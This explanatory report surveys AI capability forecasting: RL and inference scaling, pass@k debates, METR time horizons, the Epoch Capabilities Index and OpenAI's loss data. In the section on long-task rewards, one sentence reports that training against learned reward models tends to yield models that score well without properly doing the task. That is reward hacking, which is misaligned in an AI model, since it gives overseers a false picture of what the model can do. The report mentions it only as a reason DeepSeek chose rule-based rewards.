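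In one programming contest, a model's score depended heavily on checking its samples. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. Selecting submissions with tests and a scoring function earned 213 points, whereas submitting samples at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. It needed no selection in that case because the contest's grader identified the working programs.

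OpenAI removed the compute figures from its charts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave much more detail about a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a fixed base model and rewarded it only for a correct final answer in the required format. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer received a score relative to the group:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

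Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and to 86.7% with voting. Its answers also grew much longer, though the training did not reward length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this training at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used in pretraining. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, that would amount to ten days of progress in a forecast based on total training compute.

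### How scores rise with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a scaling law for RL. They fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of correct answers before RL, and A is the ceiling that share approaches as RL compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one set of runs B was about 2, so the model had made about 10% of its eventual gain at a third of C_mid and about 90% at three times C_mid.

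Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and it closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. But they tested on problems held out from the training set, and performance on those is much easier to forecast than performance on unfamiliar work.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested extrapolation by fitting curves to the first part of two runs and then training for nearly twice as long. Predictions for mathematics held up, while those for coding and planning were less reliable. They also found that a straight line in log compute, which has no ceiling, often fitted the early data as well as the sigmoid did, so a forecaster with only those data could not have told which curve later performance would follow. With further training, the model trained only on mathematics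 stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

The ceiling also depends on the training recipe and the base model. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed training at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much RL compute.

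Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts to compare the gains from RL compute and inference compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute took o1 from about 20% to 80% on AIME, but a hundredfold increase in RL compute only took it from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart combining o1 and o3 is consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute.

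Ord then estimated, based partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, that using 1,000 times more inference compute improves capability as much as using 100 times more pretraining compute. Together, these rates imply that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next.

Even so, early RL gains required little extra compute because RL started from such a small base. If RL compute grows tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. An xAI chart suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected another jump or two in reasoning before RL could no longer be scaled up with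 little added compute.

Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is weak, because it relies on slopes read from a few points on charts that give no compute numbers. Better RL algorithms can also steepen the curve. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their own recipe had more than twice the slope of the method DeepSeek used.

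This objection is strong. If scores run from zero to 100%, Ord's figure corresponds to a B of about 0.3, whereas at B = 2 a model needs only four times the compute to go from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. The settings are very different, since Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on one fixed set of problems and approached a ceiling of about 61%. Still, the gap is too large to assume that an exponent from one setting holds in another. Measured capability has risen faster since 2024, but that alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from RL.

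### Whether RL adds ability or draws it out

If RL only draws out abilities that pretraining has already produced, then the base model limits what RL can achieve, and pretraining loss might still predict that limit. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@128 is 99.9%. After RL, it solves one problem 80% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 has risen to 40%, but pass@128 has fallen to 50%.

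Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models scored higher when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128.

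With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the successful answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 it had solved, and the RL-trained model did so on 23 of its 25. Guessing can't explain much of the base model's success on these problems.

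Some later experiments agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 word problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned one of two strategies during fine-tuning became better at it through RL but did not pick up the other. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed a model's outputs without reshaping how it represented arithmetic errors internally. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.)

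The main reply came from longer training. In a project called ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a starker example, in which a model failed every problem in one family of tasks even with 128 attempts each, but solved them all after RL in stages. This looks like more than a modest sharpening, but it doesn't prove that the base model had no chance, because a solution it finds once in 10,000 attempts would show up in 128 attempts only about 1% of the time.

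Another reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), proposed a metric that counts an attempt as a success only when both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Using this metric can change the comparison in RL's favour.

The model's training before RL may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a pretraining checkpoint, but mainly improved pass@1 when the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. Prior training can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had also gone straight from pretraining to RL.

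By late 2026 it was clear that RL can either lower or raise pass@1024 while raising pass@1. Cheng and colleagues most often saw pass@1024 fall. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems and found that some became solvable even though the base model had failed them in all 256 attempts. As training went on, problems that the model stopped solving increasingly offset these gains.

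Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that a model used on 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method missing from the base model's 16 attempts at that question. However, a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such 16-attempt samples. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses each of its existing strategies can by itself widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

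Researchers can study the effects of RL more closely in chess because they can calculate the probability a model assigns to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

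The evidence suggests that RL usually reweights what a model can already do, with large gains possible where success was very rare. For a forecaster, reweighting can matter as much as a new ability. If a job has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right half the time finishes about once in 10^15 attempts, which is too many to run. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model finishes 61% of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time. This fits Epoch AI's observation that RL makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference compute could reach before.

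### Adding RL and inference to a forecast

Shen and colleagues' experiments also suggest how to keep loss in a forecast. They varied pretraining and RL separately and found that scores followed

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. f converts loss into a score at C_ref. The slope g rises with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N. At a fixed amount of RL compute, loss predicted the ranking of models' scores with a correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. It predicted scores after heavy RL better than scores before any RL.

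On this evidence, forecasts based on loss need one more input but can otherwise stay as they are. But the chess models had at most a billion parameters, and the only check on language used one model of that size, trained on mathematics. The law also applies only to single attempts at puzzles that the models could partly solve.

A forecaster who prefers one number could redefine effective compute. Ord's exchange rates imply

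effective compute = C × I^(2/3) × S^(1/3)

where C is effective pretraining compute, and I and S are the factors by which inference compute per task and RL compute have grown since some baseline year. If effective compute otherwise grows fourfold a year, ten times more inference compute brings a forecast forward by 1.1 years, and ten times more RL compute by about seven months. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a range for the inference exponent of 0.5 to 1, which means 10 to 20 months for the same tenfold increase.

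These exponents must vary across models and tasks. Shen and colleagues found that RL improves performance faster in models pretrained on more text, and the value of inference compute depends on how easily someone can check the answers. Ho's best guess of a tenfold annual gain from software already includes post-training, so a forecaster who adds a term for RL has to remove its contribution from the software term to avoid counting it twice.

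The RL term may matter less in future than it did between 2024 and 2026. In Shen and colleagues' extrapolation, the best share of compute for RL rises only from about 20% to 28% as models grow from 50 million to 680 million parameters. If developers settle on a fairly stable share, RL and pretraining will grow together, and total training compute will again be a reasonable measure. The move from almost no RL to a large share would then have been a one-time gain that older forecasts did not include.

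Inference compute also needs its own term because TAI has to be in wide use, so a forecast must include a limit on the cost of each task. When Ord compared two Claude models, most of the improvement from RL came with reasoning about 30 times longer, which makes each use about 30 times as expensive. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, which would cancel a thirtyfold increase in one and a half to two years. In one of its examples, models needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a hard mathematics benchmark in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models that learned from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with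 2.6-fold for compute capacity.

### When the reward comes at the end of a long task

Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token. In RL, a reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is, and only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. This difference is close to what Cotra's effective horizon length was meant to capture.

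So far, pretraining has reduced the number of long samples a model needs far more than Cotra's formula allowed. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million attempts. At Cotra's three or four words per subjective second, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 35 subjective minutes, a medium horizon. Under the formula, a model with 10^11 parameters would need about 10^12 samples of that length, 200,000 times as many as R1-Zero used. Kokotajlo's view that a pretrained model needs relatively few long samples looks right for contest mathematics.

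Longer tasks would still require more compute. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. For a model with 10^11 active parameters, 5.3 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If each attempt took 10 million tokens, the total would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 8% of Grok 4's total training compute. This assumes the same number of attempts, although rarer successes would probably require more.

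Time could become a tighter limit than compute. If each attempt includes an experiment that takes a day, 10,400 updates in sequence would take 28 years. Developers can update a model while earlier attempts are still running, but Khatri and colleagues got the best results when training ran at most eight updates ahead. Running eight updates ahead would cut the time to about three and a half years.

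More frequent rewards would reduce both costs, as Cotra expected. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that rewards for final outcomes take little compute but give a weak training signal, while learned verifiers can score intermediate reasoning but use more inference compute. Learned verifiers can also be wrong. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because training against them tends to produce models that score well without doing the task properly. The compute needed for RL on research that takes weeks to show a result therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can build a verifier that reliably judges unfinished work.

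## Forecasting from measured capability, 2025 to 2026

Because reinforcement learning and inference compute can change capability at a given loss, many forecasters since 2025 have based their forecasts on tests of finished models. They mostly use METR's task time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Forecasters can extend the trend in either measure, but they still have to decide which horizon or score would be transformative.

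### METR's task time horizon

METR gives models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times people on many of the same tasks. It measures a task's difficulty by the average time of the people who succeeded. Version 1.1 of the suite, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. According to Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, about a quarter of the tasks are single, very short steps of software work.

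METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if h is eight hours and α is 0.6, the model has a 70% chance of success on a two-hour task and reaches 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less. METR reports both the 50% and the 80% horizon. Both are measured in the time a person needs, and the model itself may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

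In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the 50% horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but that its doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Version 1.1 of *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed in January 2026 that the record would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March she thought this much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

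METR's newest update, from November 2026, adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the old suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the earlier plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

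The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the human completion times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates. Of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, that is almost five months of progress. Assigning stronger people to harder tasks could also change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done so.

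It also matters whose time METR measures. Lewis notes that on tasks from maintaining METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times faster than the people it usually timed. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours may take only one for someone who knows the project.

### Task length and training feedback

Cotra's effective horizon length, by contrast, measures how much data a model must process before its trainers can tell whether a change helped. A ten-hour programming job with automatic tests after each change is long by METR's measure but gives feedback within minutes. Choosing a research direction might take an hour, but finding out whether the choice was good could take months. A longer effective horizon raises the compute requirement and moves the forecast date for TAI later, while a longer task horizon is a sign that TAI is closer.

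AI Futures Project used Cotra's idea to explain why models struggle with long tasks. Developers train models mostly on tasks that are short and easy to grade, because a billion attempts at a ten-hour video game would take ten billion hours of play. People practise tasks of many lengths as they grow up, and they start with an ability to learn efficiently, which Cotra had traced to evolution.

If this explanation is right, models should be weakest where feedback is slow or unclear. METR's results on judgement fit that prediction, though evaluation design and philosophy differ from programming in many other ways. The explanation also suggests that a time horizon measured on software tasks could overstate how close models are to doing research, since most of METR's original tasks can be scored automatically.

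### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can compare models only over a narrow range. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. The ECI joins many benchmarks of different difficulty, using the formula

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI adjusts the formula for benchmarks where guessing earns points.

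The formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, model A scores 27% and model B scores 88%. By the formula, A is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty and B is two units above it, so B is three units ahead of A. On the harder one, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is two units ahead of B and therefore five units ahead of A.

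Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so Epoch AI searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. The original version used around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Barry later changed the statistical method to get better estimates of uncertainty (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026).

The scores show only relative positions. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with degrees Celsius, the zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 50% more capability than a score of 100.

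Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to reasoning models released up to June, predicted about 168 for November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. A single overall score can hide differences between models, though. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, it set a record in mathematics but trailed on software engineering by 164 to 167.

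Epoch AI also combines the index with data on training compute to estimate how much of the progress came from software. The idea is to compare how scores change with compute and with time. If tenfold more compute adds a points at a fixed date, and each year adds s points at fixed compute, then a year of better software is worth multiplying compute by

10^(s/a)

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. With compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow about thirtyfold, and software would account for slightly more than half of the annual gain. The split is uncertain because newer frontier models also tend to use more compute, which makes the effects of release date and compute hard to separate. The estimate also counts gains from longer reasoning as software, although they use more inference compute.

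### The acceleration around 2024

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to record ECI scores from late 2021 to late 2025, with the breakpoint estimated from the data. In the best fit, scores rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, so some acceleration is likely, but the break could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. A similar analysis of METR's time horizon found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

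Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to earlier results and tested how well each predicted the next six months. For the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating also did well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved by 14 ECI points a year and other models by 6.

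Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models, but heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. It also warns that the three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where RL is easy to apply because developers can check answers automatically. A fourth index, based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

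Lewis suggests that changes in the tests could have produced much of the apparent acceleration. The many new benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. In Lewis's analysis, their slopes averaged about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. METR's suite has a similar change, from single-step tasks to longer ones. Success on a task with many steps is more sensitive to small improvements in each step, so scores on the longer tasks should rise more steeply. METR's scores began to climb faster at about the point where the longer tasks begin, so the two measures may share a flaw and confirm each other less than they seem to.

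Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Steeper slopes would also appear if the new benchmarks separated models better and the ECI accounted for this correctly. WeirdML V2 fits both explanations, because it is a single benchmark that did not change and recent RL has not targeted it. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably.

The blogger nostalgebraist has argued that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. Epoch AI's scores give this some support. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points between March 2023 and May 2024, then by 14 in the seven months to the release of o1. After that, it rose about 14 points a year until April 2026. Anthropic's best score rose about 11 points a year between February and November 2025, then 23 points a year until June 2026. These rates depend on the chosen start and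 end dates, and single scores are uncertain by several points. But if the argument is right, the combined frontier could seem to accelerate continually even though each company sped up only once, which would be a weaker reason to expect further acceleration.

### Which horizon would be transformative

Measuring capability directly removes the need to guess what a model with a given loss can do today, but forecasts still depend on AI models reaching a level that no one has observed. METR suggested a 50% time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, for two reasons. The first, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, was that a system better than most experts given a month could write large applications and make new scientific discoveries. The second was that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so a model with this horizon might be able to learn the context of a job.

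AI Futures Project pointed out that no time horizon obviously counts as human level. People in METR's experiments had a 50% horizon of only about an hour, probably because they gave up on long tasks that meant little to them. Outside experiments, people manage projects that last decades by dividing them into stages and learning new skills as needed. A model that acquired the same general abilities might handle tasks of almost any length. Extending its horizon from one year to 100,000 years could require fewer new skills than extending it from one second to one day, in which case the horizon would grow faster than exponentially.

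The table shows the effect of these choices. It starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and gives the time the horizon takes to reach each of four possible thresholds. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

| Required 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | 4 months, then 10% shorter each time |
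|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 4.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | 5.2 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,200 years | 17.6 | 10.3 years | 5.9 years | 2.8 years |

At a steady four months per doubling, raising the threshold from one month to 1,200 years delays the forecast date by over four and a half years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is less than two years, and even an infinite horizon arrives within 40 months. The threshold then matters less, but the forecast depends on how quickly the doublings shorten.

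The case for shortening is largely theoretical. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a model able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. But Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the post-2024 trend at 50% success, and at 80% it was on the trend or slightly below it.

The ECI has no obvious threshold either. The frontier, starting from 174 and gaining 14 points a year, would reach 200 in about two years and 300 in nine. The scale gives no reason to choose one of these scores over the other as the threshold, because its numbers depend on two arbitrarily chosen reference points.

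### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures model

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from AI Futures Project, came with a forecast for the "superhuman coder", an AI that can program at least as well as the best people. The forecasters chose this milestone because they expected such systems to speed up AI research itself. They asked experts and people with strong forecasting records to estimate the horizon it would require, the current doubling time and the chance that growth would speed up or slow down. They then ran simulations with these estimates.

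One expert's 80% interval for the required horizon ran from 16 to 4,000 working hours, centred on about six weeks. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, put the upper end at 1,200 years. Lifland thought a real horizon of a few months would be enough, but was unsure how well METR's tasks represented real work. A model might need a far longer horizon on those tasks before it could do a few months of real work.

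The resulting medians were December 2028 for Lifland, October 2027 for Nikola Jurkovic of METR, and January 2032 for the forecasting company FutureSearch. Lifland's and Jurkovic's distributions peaked around 2027 despite major disagreements about the inputs.

The AI Futures model of December 2025 brought compute back in. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would find more valuable for coding than all its human software engineers. The forecasters choose an 80% horizon for this milestone, convert it into the effective compute needed to reach it, and estimate when developers will have that much. The horizon replaces the brain-sized model or target loss that earlier forecasts used to set the compute requirement.

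In a January note, METR (2026) raised two objections to extending horizons this far. First, its tasks are self-contained and include no repeated exchanges with a person, while most human work that lasts months involves other people. It is therefore unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need a manager's feedback. Second, METR noted that the AI Futures model is highly sensitive to how growth accelerates towards an infinite horizon, and that there is little data on this, though it accepted that there is a good argument for the horizon eventually becoming infinite.

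The forecasters have also changed the required horizon in response to their impressions of new models. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At his new doubling time of four months, the shorter horizon alone would bring the date forward by about six months under steady growth. His median for the Automated Coder moved further, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so new data and the faster doubling time probably account for much of the change. The forecasters acknowledged the horizon trend's flaws but considered it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation.

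By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had also conceded, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth could lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways to set the compute requirement, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at those companies.

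The forecasters preferred to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. They estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extend that trend to the level they expect from an Automated Coder. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast and (uplift − 1) doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after a year and a half. Uplift is closer to the milestone than performance on test tasks is, but the forecasters still have to choose how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

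In November their forecasts moved again, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of its arrival before 2029. The update relied on an estimate of the speed of research, which is closer than a task horizon to what the forecasters want to predict but much harder to measure from outside a company.

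### Saturated tests and unequal intervals

As models solve most of METR's tasks, their horizons become harder to estimate. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. Lewis found that the horizon doubles each time the share of tasks solved rises by about 6 percentage points. In a suite of 228 tasks, 6 percentage points is only about 14 tasks.

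Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 30 one-month tasks would take about 10,000 working hours. METR can estimate the human times instead, as it did for most of the long tasks in version 1.1, but the horizon then depends more on those estimates. Adding harder benchmarks can extend the ECI, though each addition may change the mix of abilities it measures.

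Lewis's more basic objection is that neither scale has equal intervals. Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 719. If capability were proportional to horizon, the gain between these two models would exceed all the progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is only 1.3 doublings. Lewis suspects that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case steady improvement in ability would appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

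A logarithmic scale doesn't fully solve this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose almost linearly with that logarithm elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

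The ECI's intervals depend on the assumed shape of the curve from capability to score. Lewis notes that straight lines cut off at 0% and 100%, which were also tested in the paper behind the index, fitted the scores about equally well. On an earlier version of the scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Epoch AI's researchers suggested that the early data were sparse, or that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the second step feel smaller. Lewis thinks both step sizes came mainly from the statistical assumptions.

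A forecast of dates doesn't strictly need equal intervals. If a curve correctly predicts when models will reach a one-month horizon, relabelling the axis won't change the date. But forecasters often choose a curve because past results form a straight line on their scale, and a line that is straight on one scale can curve on another. Equal intervals also matter when someone takes a steeper line as evidence that capability is improving faster. Lewis's objection is therefore strongest against claims about acceleration and extrapolations far beyond the measured range.

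Lewis considers economic measures the least bad alternative, because they concern effects people care about directly. The link between horizon and such effects has been weak so far. While horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies found changes in software engineers' productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Revenue and employment are imperfect measures too, because they depend on prices, competition and slow adoption as well as on capability. They may also change too late to give much warning of TAI.

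## Loss and capability inside OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

A model's loss on unseen text can keep falling as its predictions improve, even after a benchmark's questions have become too easy to measure progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) finds that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But leading developers almost never disclosed their models' losses until Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's on 4 December. Forecasters could then compare the losses of frontier models with what those models could do.

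### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. According to a Weights & Biases account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, it does this because models trained on huge amounts of internet text have often seen public test questions or close variants, so a higher score may only reflect memorization.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main loss values from Pachocki's essay. They are in nats per token, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. The last two columns convert them to perplexity and the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

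| Log-perplexity | Model or event | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 2.48 | 40% |
| 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 2.14 | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Small gains, such as the ten percentage points since GPT-3.5, compound over a long text. The model at 0.76 assigns a 100-token passage of typical held-out code about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

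Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, and that other methods mostly "harness" the intelligence this produces. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply that knowledge. Pachocki also reports that written-out reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so the loss curve does not show what a model gains from thinking longer.

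### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the company's newest internal model. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

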